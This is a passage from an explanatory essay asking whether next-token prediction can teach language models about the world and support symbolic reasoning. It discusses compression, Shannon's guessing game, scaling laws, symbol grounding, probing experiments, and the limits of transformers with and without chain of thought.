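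### Watson and Kurzweil's plan

The most famous success of the period came in February 2011, when IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the best players in the history of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson had no internet connection and relied on a stored library of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts. For each clue, it searched the library for possible answers and scored the evidence for each one in many ways. It then combined the scores using weights learned from old clues, and buzzed in only if it was confident enough. With this method, IBM did not have to translate the whole library into logic first.

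But a quiz is much easier than Turing's game. The answer is usually a name or a short phrase, and nobody asks a follow-up question. Even so, Watson once repeated a wrong answer that Jennings had just given, because it received the clues as text and could not hear the other players. It also answered Toronto, a Canadian city, when the final clue of one game was about a US city.

In December 2012 Google hired the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. He had just published a theory that the brain's cortex is a hierarchy of some 300 million pattern recognizers. When a person reads, the lowest ones respond to pen strokes, higher ones to letters and words, and higher ones still to ideas. Kurzweil wanted to build a model of language with similar layers and have it read the web for meaning. By 2017 his group's neural networks were suggesting short replies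 to messages in Gmail, which was useful but far from understanding the web. Today's language models also have many layers, but each layer's role emerges in training, without anyone assigning one to words and another to ideas.

### Why the symbolic route stalled

A fixed vocabulary of relations can't have been the main obstacle to conversation, because systems without one did not lead to conversation either. A program limited to 55 relations about teams, books and companies can do nothing with Ann and Bob. TextRunner had no such limit, and ReVerb, a later system from Etzioni's group, collected more than 1.5 million relation phrases. The drawback was that "bought" and "purchased" were separate relations until another program grouped them.

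Accumulating errors damaged NELL in 2010, but its later improvement suggests that deletions and human corrections could keep them under control. OLLIE made many mistakes even though it did not keep retraining on its own output. Mausam and colleagues traced 32% of its errors to faulty parsing, 14% to missed context and 12% to information that does not fit in a triple.

More computing power would have helped with parsing. Parsing the web took too much computation in 2007, but OLLIE used parsing in 2012. More computing power would not have solved every problem, such as NELL continuing to search for countries after finding most of them early on.

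A lack of common sense explains more of the failures. Anyone who knows what a browser is would not list persistent cookies as baked goods. Cyc was the most direct attempt to supply this knowledge. It failed, but it had only a twentieth of the assertions Lenat thought necessary, so its failure does not show that the idea was wrong.

The programs also discarded much of the text, which none of these explanations accounts for. Mausam and colleagues marked every relation between pairs of noun phrases in 50 sentences, and OLLIE, which they had tuned to avoid doubtful cases, found 47% of them. Even a complete and accurate list of triples would have been more like a reference book than a person, because it would have left out jokes, apologies and the way one remark leads to another, and conversation depends on all of these.

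### Counting words instead

Halevy and colleagues, all then at Google, argued for relying on large amounts of ordinary text instead of knowledge encoded by hand. One project had encoded a chemistry textbook in logic for $10,000 a page. At that price, encoding the trillion pages then on the web would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. They noted that the biggest successes in language processing were speech recognition and translation, where people already produce transcripts and translations for their own purposes, so researchers could use these without paying anyone to label them.

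The language models of the time were mostly huge tables of short word sequences and their probabilities. In 2006 Google released counts for sequences of up to five words, taken from a trillion words of web text full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences. Halevy and colleagues thought the extra size more than made up for these errors. In their experience, simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less.

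Such tables use only the last few words to predict the next one. To predict "on" after "The kettle was cold, so she switched it", a five-word table can use only "so she switched it", and "cold" is one word too far back. Using longer sequences doesn't solve the problem, because most of them never occur even in a trillion words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10²⁵ possible sequences of five. The essay acknowledged that a method was missing, saying the trillion words could support a complete model of some tasks "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data".

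"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" was right about the value of unlabelled text, which today's language models also learn from. Its advice about how to represent that text has held up less well. It recommended sticking to words, on the grounds that abstract representations with no counterpart in language were hard to learn and tended to lose information. Transformers instead turn every token into a long list of numbers, most of which correspond to no word.

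### Symbols inside hybrid systems

Defenders of symbolic methods now mostly want to combine them with language models. Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made this case in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). According to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, they argued that language models match patterns instead of reasoning, and would need to work with a system like Cyc to become trustworthy. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) accepts that language models do very well on tasks that require knowledge of the world, but objects that this knowledge is mostly implicit, so it is hard to guarantee when or how a model will use it. People can inspect and correct explicit facts. Mausam's *Open Information Extraction Systems and Downstream Applications* similarly defends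 triples as a useful intermediate step for other programs.

This argument is good wherever a single wrong step matters, as in a proof or a medical record. It is weaker for the Turing test, since people misremember things too and a judge does not ask for guarantees. A hybrid would also probably use the language model to turn ordinary sentences into a form that a logic program can use, which the earlier programs failed to do. Lenat had originally planned to build the logic first and add the reading later.

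## Why would learning to predict text teach a machine about the world?

Unlike the programs that collected triples, a language model has to predict every token, so it learns from all of the text. But it learns only by guessing what comes next. Nobody tells it what a kettle is for, or that people can be wrong about where they left their keys. A machine can reach human-level AI by reading text only if guessing the next token can teach it such things.

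### Prediction loss

The standard score for a language model is its average surprise. If the model gave the next token a probability of p, its surprise at that token is −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, a token with a probability of one quarter costs 2 bits, and a token the model was certain of costs nothing. Prediction loss is the average cost over a text of n tokens:

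L = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here tᵢ is the token at position i, and the bar means "given the tokens before it". Suppose a text begins "The kettle was cold, so" and continues with "she switched it on". A model might do as follows.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Surprise, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| she | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| switched | 0.0625 | 4.00 |
| it | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| on | 0.9 | 0.15 |

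The total is 7.15 bits, so the loss is 1.79 bits per token. A model that had learned English grammar but nothing about kettles might give "on" and "off" a probability of 0.5 each. The word "on" would then add 1 bit to the total, and the loss would rise to 2 bits per token. Learning what people do with cold kettles lowers the total for this sentence by 0.85 bits, and training favours any change to the model that lowers the total.

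### From guessing to compressing

A model with a lower prediction loss on a text can also compress it into fewer bits, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains. A method called arithmetic coding starts with the numbers between 0 and 1 and gives each possible first token a slice as wide as the probability the model assigns it. It then moves to the slice for "she", divides that slice among the possible second tokens, and repeats the process for each token that follows. After four tokens the slice is about 0.007 wide, and any number inside it identifies the whole phrase. Writing down such a number takes about 8 bits, while the phrase's 18 characters would take 144 bits in an ordinary text file. A receiver running the same model can recover the text exactly by checking which slices the number falls in.

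The idea predates language models that could use it well. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and told them the correct letter after each mistake. The person guessed 89 of the 129 letters and spaces correctly. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations are possible.

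Shannon then rewrote the passage with a dash in place of each letter the subject had guessed correctly. He argued that this version, though it had fewer letters, contained as much information as the original because an identical twin of the subject could restore it. The twin would make the same guesses, so a dash would mean the guess was right, and the remaining letters would correct the twin's mistakes. Language models make this method practical because two computers can run identical copies of the same model.

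In another version, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took. With 100 earlier letters to go on, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, the true information per letter, H, lies between two bounds:

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The upper bound holds because the list of guess counts carries the same information as the text, so H can't exceed the number of bits per letter needed to store that list. The lower bound would be exact only if the letters still possible at each point were all equally likely. With 100 letters of context, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. 26 letters and a space would need 4.76 bits per letter if all were equally likely, so most of a printed page is predictable. Shannon acknowledged that his samples were small. In *Refining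 the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney later replayed the guessing game with programs whose probabilities he knew, and put the true value near 1 bit per letter.

In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) played Shannon's game with four language models, which give probabilities directly instead of guessing repeatedly. With 100 characters of context, the models' losses on web text fell within Shannon's bounds. The loss kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context tested, although Shannon had concluded from his results that more context would hardly help. Spelling rules don't stretch over several pages, so the improvement presumably comes from such things as what an article is about and who has appeared in it. A model that uses these is using more than the habits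 of English.

### Would a perfect compressor pass the Turing test?

Mahoney thought so. *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, from 1999, argues that compressing text as well as possible is harder than winning Turing's game. Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* gives the steps. Suppose a machine knows the probability P(s) that people would produce any given string of text s. When a judge asks question q, the machine can work out the probability of each possible answer a:

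P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

Here qa is the question followed by the answer. If the machine picks its answers with these probabilities, it answers as people do, and the judge cannot tell it from a person. People differ, but Mahoney thought this made the machine's task easier, because a judge who expects people to vary will accept an odd answer.

People converse well but are hopeless at compressing files, which is an obvious objection to Mahoney's argument. He replied that people can do the difficult part, which is knowing that "roses are red" is likelier than "roses are rod", but they can't compute exactly the same probabilities twice, because neurons are noisy and people learn and forget. This seems right. The weakness in his argument is that it is about a perfect model, so we can infer very little from it about how well a machine would talk if its predictions were merely good.

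The Hutter Prize, funded by and named after the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, shows how wide this gap can be. Since 2006 it has paid people to compress text from Wikipedia, currently a one-gigabyte file, without losing a character. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the record in April 2026 was 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original size. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 and won €7,950. The next winner has to get below 109,685,197 bytes. At least one other entry, *cmix-obias*, builds on Orav and Knoll's program.

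The record is about 0.89 bits per character, well within Shannon's range for human readers, yet the winning program is nowhere near able to hold a conversation. Its score is that low partly because the file is full of formatting tags, which are easy to compress. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether the entries are learning syntax, semantics or only formatting, and suspects that recent ones fit this file too closely. Bits per character is a fair measure for comparing two programs on the same text, but a poor one for comparing a program on Wikipedia with a person reading a biography.

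The prize has also had very little to do with the language models that did learn to converse. Entrants have to count the size of their decompression program, since otherwise they could hide a copy of Wikipedia inside it. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that this sensible rule now excludes the systems worth testing. If a model is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text, it needs about 800 terabytes of text to make up for its extra size. The essay proposes having models predict future edits to Wikipedia instead, which nobody can hide in a program because nobody has written them yet.

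Large models compress data very well if their own size isn't counted. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang and colleagues (2023) tested Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model trained mainly on text. It shrank fragments of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and sound, reduced them to 58.5% and 30.3%. Chinchilla had learned to pick up regularities in unfamiliar data as it processed them, which takes more than remembering English phrases. But its 70 billion internal numbers, at two bytes each, would take up 140 gigabytes, so it would finish a distant last in Hutter's contest, where the model's size counts.

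### What the next word can depend on

Learning to predict text may teach a machine about the world because people write about things, so what they write next often depends on those things. For example, if an invoice lists 17 boxes at £24 each and then gives a total, the next number is 408. A model that has learned only that the total has three digits has to spread its probability evenly over 900 numbers, which gives a loss of 9.8 bits, while a model that can multiply has a loss close to zero.

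A model with limited space can't store all the text it reads, so it benefits from compressing examples into the shorter rule behind them. Memorizing invoices would not help it much with new ones, because there are 8,100 ways to pair two two-digit numbers and 810,000 ways to pair two three-digit numbers. A procedure for multiplying covers all of these pairs and takes much less space.

The next word in a story can depend on what a character believes. For example, a story might read, "Ann leaves her keys in the drawer and goes out. Bob moves them to his coat. Ann comes back and looks for her keys in the..." A model that tracks only the keys will predict "coat". To predict "drawer", it must also track what Ann saw, which the flat triples in the last section did not record.

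But a model could use shortcuts in both examples. The invoice total must end in 8, because 7 times 4 is 28, and rounding both numbers to 20 gives an estimate of 400. These two tricks could narrow the total to ten candidates between 350 and 450, leaving 3.3 bits of uncertainty. The model would get about two thirds of the benefit of multiplication without being able to multiply. Stories like the one about Ann's keys are a standard test in child psychology, so a model may have read enough of them to know how they end. Training on prediction rewards a good rule of thumb nearly as much as knowledge of the world, and a model may learn the rule of thumb first.

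Learning about the world may also lower the loss very little. In the kettle sentence, "switched" adds more to the loss than the other three tokens together. Even complete knowledge of kettles would leave most of that loss, because the woman might equally have filled the kettle, or given up and drunk water. Most of the loss comes from choices like this one, along with names, spellings and layout. If one token in a million depended on a multiplication, learning to multiply would lower the loss by only about 0.00001 bits per token.

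This objection shows that loss is a poor measure of what a model has learned, but not that a model will never learn to multiply. Training adjusts the model at each token, so it still gets adjusted towards the right total on the invoice, however rare invoices are. The model also runs out of easy patterns to learn. When Scheibner and colleagues followed a model with 1.7 billion internal numbers through its training, its predictions from short stretches of text soon became nearly as good as they would get, while its predictions from long stretches improved much more slowly. We would expect this if a model learned common patterns first and rarer ones later.

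### Predicting is not the same task as imitating

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023) that a system trained on human writing could exceed the abilities of the people who wrote it, contrary to a common view. GPTs are OpenAI's family of language models. Predicting text means giving a high probability to what a particular person did write, which can be harder than writing it, while imitation only requires writing something that a person might have written.

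Predicting text can be harder than writing it, so the task doesn't stop getting harder at human level. For example, a textbook might say "8051 = 83 × 97". The author probably started with 83 and 97 and multiplied them, which takes a few seconds. A model reading from left to right reaches 8051 first and has to find its factors. With primes hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them easily, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the result. Similarly, a scientist reporting a measurement only had to read the instrument, but a model would have to work out what the instrument would show.

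Several readers accepted this conclusion but disputed what followed from it. One pointed out that a task with no upper limit tells you very little about how far a limited system will get. Predicting everything that reaches a human eye would eventually require knowing all of physics, and people get by without that. Another saw no reason to think that current designs could ever approach such feats with a realistic amount of text. Yudkowsky replied that he was rebutting one bad argument, the claim that imitation limits ability. He did rebut it, but that doesn't show that models will become more capable. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar comparison with people, who on one level of description are predictors of their next sensory input. On this view, the phrase "next-token predictor" describes what a model trains to do, but not how it does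 it.

Models passed people at predicting text surprisingly early. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) tested both on the same collection of web pages. It compared how often the top guess was right, and also perplexity, which expresses prediction loss as a number of equally likely options (a loss of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4). People did worse on both measures than GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which were small even for 2022.

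Neither of those models could have kept up a conversation for long. This counts against Mahoney's belief that a program that could predict his Wikipedia file as well as a person would have solved language modelling. We would also expect this result if most of the loss is trivial, because a model can predict spellings, names and set phrases better than people do and still lose track of Ann. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have beaten people by storing more general knowledge than any person has, and that a good predictor may still be bad at planning.

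Predicting also differs from conversing because a model in training always continues text that people wrote, while in conversation it also has to continue its own. If it writes that a chess piece is gone when the piece is still on the board, it will base its next move on a mistake that hardly any chess book contains. Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought such errors would build up until the text became nonsense, while others thought a model could notice and correct them, as people do.

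### What the scaling formula predicts

Loss falls so regularly as models grow that researchers can forecast it. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models in 2022 and fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens the model reads. The term with N is the prediction error added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the error added by the limited amount of text. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless text, because nobody can predict exactly what people will write.

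Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the original paper's plots and found that the formula, with its published constants, did not fit them. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded the constants enough to bias the predictions. Its margins of error were also far too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required over 600,000 experiments, and the team had probably run fewer than 500. The table gives both sets of constants, with loss measured in natural-log units of about 1.44 bits each.

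| Constant | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |

For Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and read 1.4 trillion tokens, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.94 and the corrected one predicts 1.97. The correction changes the predicted loss only slightly, but it also changes the advice on how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated this division in three ways, and the original formula gave a different answer from the other two methods. With the corrected constants, all three methods imply that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested that advice against various changes to the analysis and found that it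 held.

In the corrected formula, 1.82 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 is the part that no increase in model size or text can remove. Doubling both the model and its training text, which takes about four times as much computing, would bring the loss down to 1.94, an improvement of less than 2%. Some of that improvement may come from the model really multiplying instead of using a rule of thumb. The formula doesn't show whether it does, because it has no term for arithmetic or for Ann's keys. Forecasting abilities from loss requires a further assumption about how the two are related.

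The formula has other limits. It assumes a supply of fresh text, which may run out. Its constants are specific to one kind of text, one way of cutting it into tokens and one training recipe. E probably also depends on how much earlier text a model can read, since Scheibner and colleagues found the loss still falling at 10,000 characters. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on such formulas, found that choices about training and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work.

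The form of the equation is also unsettled. Hoffmann's version adds the loss from having a small model to the loss from having too little text. *Skaling* (2026) links the two terms, as an earlier formula did. On one large set of training runs, its error in extrapolating to bigger models was about a third of Hoffmann's, though the two were almost equal on the furthest extrapolations. These improvements are in predicting the loss, and they don't change what we know about how loss relates to knowledge.

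### Words without things

Some critics think no reduction in loss could be enough, because text contains only words. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more symbols, so the learner would never find out what any of them meant. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He proposed connecting at least some of the symbols to things through the senses.

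Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the objection to language models in 2020, in *Climbing towards NLU*. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has no idea what to suggest because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

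Bender and Koller used the story to distinguish form, the marks on the page, from meaning, the connection between those marks and what somebody wants to communicate about the world. They argued that a system with access only to form cannot learn meaning. The octopus lacks this connection between words and the world, which is called grounding.

Mahoney had already given the standard reply, that a machine can learn through words anything a judge can test in words, as a blind person learns that the sky is blue. Like the earlier point about cycling, this defends learning from text only as a way to pass the Turing test. It also assumes that somebody has written the relevant facts down, which Dreyfus and Lenat would both have doubted.

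The octopus also has much less to learn from, because it only overhears two people chatting, while a language model reads survival guides, carpentry manuals and many accounts of meeting bears. Today's models give sensible answers to questions like the islander's, so the story has not held up well as a forecast of what a text-trained machine would be unable to say. Only that forecast matters for the Turing test. The models' success doesn't affect the story's argument about meaning, because a critic who thinks meaning requires contact with things can accept any number of good answers and still say that the machine doesn't know what a bear is.

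### Looking inside the predictor

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of the things its text describes. The cleanest experiments use games, because the researcher knows the exact state of the game at each move. Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. They trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million randomly played games. The model saw only the names of squares, such as E3, and nobody told it the rules or that there was a board. It learned to predict legal moves and chose an illegal one about 0.01% of the time.

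To find out how, the researchers trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict what was on each square from the model's internal numbers. The probe was wrong on only 1.7% of squares. This showed that the information was there, but not that the model used it. So they changed the internal numbers to represent a board with a single disc flipped, without changing the list of moves. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that position. This is strong evidence that the model had learned something like the board from the moves alone and was using it to make its predictions.

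Ordinary language models contain information about real geography. In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark gave the Llama 2 models the names of thousands of places and used simple probes to estimate each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal numbers. For the largest model, the estimates accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in coordinates among places around the world. Probes could also recover when historical figures died and when artworks were released. This is weaker evidence than the Othello result, because many web pages state where a city is, and finding a location inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it to give directions.

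A model can also predict well without having learned the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) test for this using the fact that every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to extend a few examples in one way rather than another. A model that has learned Newton's mechanics should extend examples in ways that fit it. The researchers repeatedly train a model a little further on small artificial datasets that fit a given theory, then check how it fills in the cases it hasn't seen.

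Researchers tested a transformer that had learned to predict the orbits of planets accurately. They trained it further on the forces acting on some planets, then had it estimate the forces on others. The formulas that best described its estimates looked nothing like Newton's law of gravitation, and they changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. The model could predict orbits without having learned the law that explains them, just as Kepler described the orbits correctly decades before Newton explained them.

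They similarly found that their Othello models tended to treat two different boards as the same if both allowed the same next moves. This fits with the earlier experiment, because which moves are legal depends on most of the board, so a model that predicts legal moves has to keep track of most of it. A model can predict a planet's orbit from its path so far without calculating a force. In both cases the model learned roughly as much about its world as the predictions required.

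It is harder to say how much a model must learn about the world to predict text, because text covers so many subjects. Unlike a model trained only on orbits, a language model has read Newton many times, along with lectures, worked problems and students' mistakes. Calculating the force helps it predict the last line of a solution in a physics textbook. The failure with orbits therefore doesn't show that language models lack Newton's law, but it does show that accurate predictions don't prove a model has learned the law. A test should require the model to use the law on a problem where predicting the usual path isn't enough.

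## Can a text predictor handle hierarchical, symbolic thinking?

A language model reads about many borrowed things, but a judge can always invent a new one. If Ann borrowed a zorb from Bob, who had bought it from Carol, most people would know that Ann should return it to Bob, even without knowing what a zorb is. To work this out, a reader has to handle nesting, because the clause about Carol is inside the sentence about Ann. The reader also needs variables, slots such as "borrower" and "thing borrowed" that can hold any content, and rules that still work for new combinations of content.

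Logic programs have variables and rules by design, but the ones that read the web had trouble translating ordinary sentences into symbols. Neural networks process such sentences easily, but their design has no obvious equivalent of a variable or a rule.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned this into an argument about the mind. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* argued against connectionism, the view that thinking is the activity of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Today's language models descend from the networks they criticised. Their argument has five steps.

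1. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John", and the same goes for thinking the two thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity.
2. It can't be an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, and that each part means roughly the same thing in both. The condition about meaning is called compositionality.
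4. Connectionist networks do not build thoughts out of parts. A network might have one unit for "John loves the girl" and no unit at all for "the girl loves John".
5. So the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts, although a network could be the hardware that a symbolic mind runs on.

They compared such a network to someone learning English from a phrase book. The learner might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, a kind of gap that native speakers never have.

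An older argument assumed that people can, in principle, understand an unlimited number of sentences. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland replied that people can barely cope with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this a poor reply, since "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" also nests clauses and is easy to follow. But they could avoid the dispute by arguing from systematicity, which appears even in four-word sentences.

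The usual connectionist reply is that networks can have parts after all. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that researchers had already built networks with structured representations. Paul Smolensky's method is a good example. It gives each role and each thing that can fill a role its own list of numbers, or vector. If **j** and **g** stand for John and the girl, and **a** and **b** for the roles of lover and loved, the network represents "John loves the girl" as

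S = **ja**ᵀ + **gb**ᵀ

Each product is a grid of numbers that ties a filler to its role. If the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, multiplying S by **a** gives **j**, because **a**ᵀ**a** is 1 and **b**ᵀ**a** is 0. The network can therefore recover who does the loving. It can also represent "the girl loves John" by swapping **j** and **g**.

*Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma this creates for connectionists. A network that can't explain systematicity is an inadequate theory of the mind, but one that explains it by running a language of thought isn't an alternative to symbols. The dilemma is a problem for a psychologist with a rival theory, but someone who only wants a machine that can think systematically would welcome a network that runs symbols.

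Symbols do not guarantee systematicity either, as the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives his example of a computer whose alphabet contains "John", "Mary" and "loves". Its program could write "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas defend the original argument in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026). They reply that a symbolic system needs an extra rule to create such a gap, while a network can have one by default. That seems right. Nothing in a network's design forces it to treat "John" and "Mary" as interchangeable parts, so in practice it would have to learn this in training.

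### What a transformer can do in one pass

A transformer uses a fixed number of layers for every token it writes, so a problem that takes too many successive steps should be one it can't solve in a single pass.

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved a version of this for two simple tasks. One is checking whether two kinds of bracket match, as they do in "([])" but not in "([)]". The other is deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s, which is equivalent to evaluating repeated negations ("it is not true that it is not true that..."), since an even number of them cancels out.

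The proof is strongest for a simplified transformer in which each attention head, the part of a layer that fetches information from other positions, reads only the position with the highest score. Hahn showed that someone who knows the model can fix a small share of the symbols, in places that attract these heads, so that the answer depends on at most a set number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. This share can be as small as one likes, as long as it isn't zero. In a long enough string, the model must then ignore some of the free symbols. But changing any one of them changes whether the count is even or odd, so the model gets some strings wrong. It fails on brackets in a similar way. Real attention heads blend information from many positions, and for these Hahn needed extra assumptions.

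Later work on more realistic models found a looser limit. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results limit a transformer that answers at once to a class of problems called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if its components can take majority votes. Such circuits can count, so they can tell whether a count is even or odd. But most computer scientists believe, without proof, that these circuits can't solve every problem that requires a long series of steps, each depending on the last.

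These limits concern inputs of any length, so they matter less for conversation than they seem to. Transformers can match brackets up to a fixed depth, and people rarely nest clauses more than a few deep. Hahn suggested that models too weak for the grammars of theoretical linguistics may still approximate natural language well. A judge could exploit these limits better with a long calculation than with a long sentence, but most human players would also fail the calculation.

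### What changes when the model writes down its steps

The expression ((3 + 4) × (9 − (2 × 3))) − 5 shows why a chain of thought helps. A model answering in one pass can work out 3 + 4 and 2 × 3 at the same time, but it can't subtract from 9 until it has the 6, multiply until it has that difference, or subtract 5 until it has the product, so the calculation takes four rounds. If each round uses at least one layer, a model with 40 layers can't evaluate an expression that needs 50 rounds, however good its arithmetic is. Some cleverer methods need fewer rounds, but if the usual beliefs about TC⁰ are correct, no fixed number of layers is enough for every expression.

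With a chain of thought, the model can write out each intermediate result.

| Line | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Question | ((3 + 4) × (9 − (2 × 3))) − 5 |
| 1 | (7 × (9 − (2 × 3))) − 5 |
| 2 | (7 × (9 − 6)) − 5 |
| 3 | (7 × 3) − 5 |
| 4 | 21 − 5 |
| 5 | 16 |

When a text predictor works through a nested expression line by line, it only has to find an innermost bracket, do one sum and copy the rest to write the next line. It goes through all its layers again for every token and can read everything it has written so far, so a deeper expression needs more lines, not more layers.

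Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token recording what the machine wrote and which way it moved along the tape. To find the symbol at the current position, the transformer adds up the earlier moves and looks for the last token it wrote when the machine was in the same place. A suitable transformer can therefore compute anything a Turing machine can compute in t steps by writing t tokens.

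The gain depends on how the number of tokens grows with the length of the input, n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no problem where it helps |
| About n | Also any task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do by reading the input once |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of n |

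A transformer that can write as many intermediate steps as it needs can simulate any Turing machine. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) also describes a proof by Li and colleagues that writing these steps lets a transformer of fixed depth solve problems that would otherwise need more and more layers.

A chain of thought also answers one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaints. They wrote that adding tape gives a Turing machine more memory without changing the machine, whereas adding memory to a network means adding units, which changes the network. A chain of thought works like tape, because the text can grow while the network stays the same. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves pointed out that people cope with harder sentences when they have pencil and paper.

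But the proofs show only that suitable settings of the network exist, not that training on text would find them. They also use idealised attention and a slightly modified transformer. A fixed power of n can be an enormous number of tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal doubted that a large model could run for that long in practice.

### Sentence trees and artificial grammars

In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning of Stanford University looked inside BERT, a transformer that Google had trained to fill in missing words, to see whether it had learned grammar. Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In "the dog that the neighbours bought barks", "dog" is one link from "barks" and "neighbours" is three.

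Hewitt and Manning looked for a single transformation of BERT's internal numbers that would make the distance between any two words match the number of links between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. With the best one they found, they rebuilt the trees of new sentences with about 82% of the links correct. The same method got only about 60% correct with a network that had random settings. BERT had therefore learned a good deal about sentence structure by filling in missing words, without being shown any trees.

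English grammar is a fairly easy test. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that a tiny model with about 100,000 parameters could learn a grammar extracted from English news text. For a harder test, they invented grammars with seven levels. The top symbol turns into two or three symbols from the level below, each of these turns into two or three more, and so on down to a string of 1s, 2s and 3s. A string can have up to 729 symbols, and any short stretch could have come from several different rules. They guessed that a person who knew the rules might need half an hour and scratch paper to check one string.

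They trained models the size of GPT-2 to predict the next symbol in such strings, without telling them the rules. Given the first 50 symbols of a new string, the better models could usually complete it correctly. There were far too many possible strings for a model to memorize. The researchers then used a probe to recover the hidden higher-level symbols from a model's internal numbers. On the hardest grammar, the probe got 93% to 100% of them right, depending on the level, compared with 45% to 71% for an untrained network.

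The attention heads also tended to link the end of each phrase to the end of the phrase next to it, even when the two were far apart. A standard parsing method needs the same information because it recognises long phrases by joining neighbouring short ones. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that the models had learned a similar method. This evidence is weaker than the Othello experiment, where changing the model's internal board changed its moves. A version of their model with fixed attention could not learn these links, but it encoded the hidden symbols about as well.

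Models trained only on perfect strings did badly when a string began with mistakes, and adding some mistakes to the training data made them much more robust. Web text, which contains many broken sentences, may therefore prepare a model for conversation better than grammatically perfect text would.

### New words in old patterns

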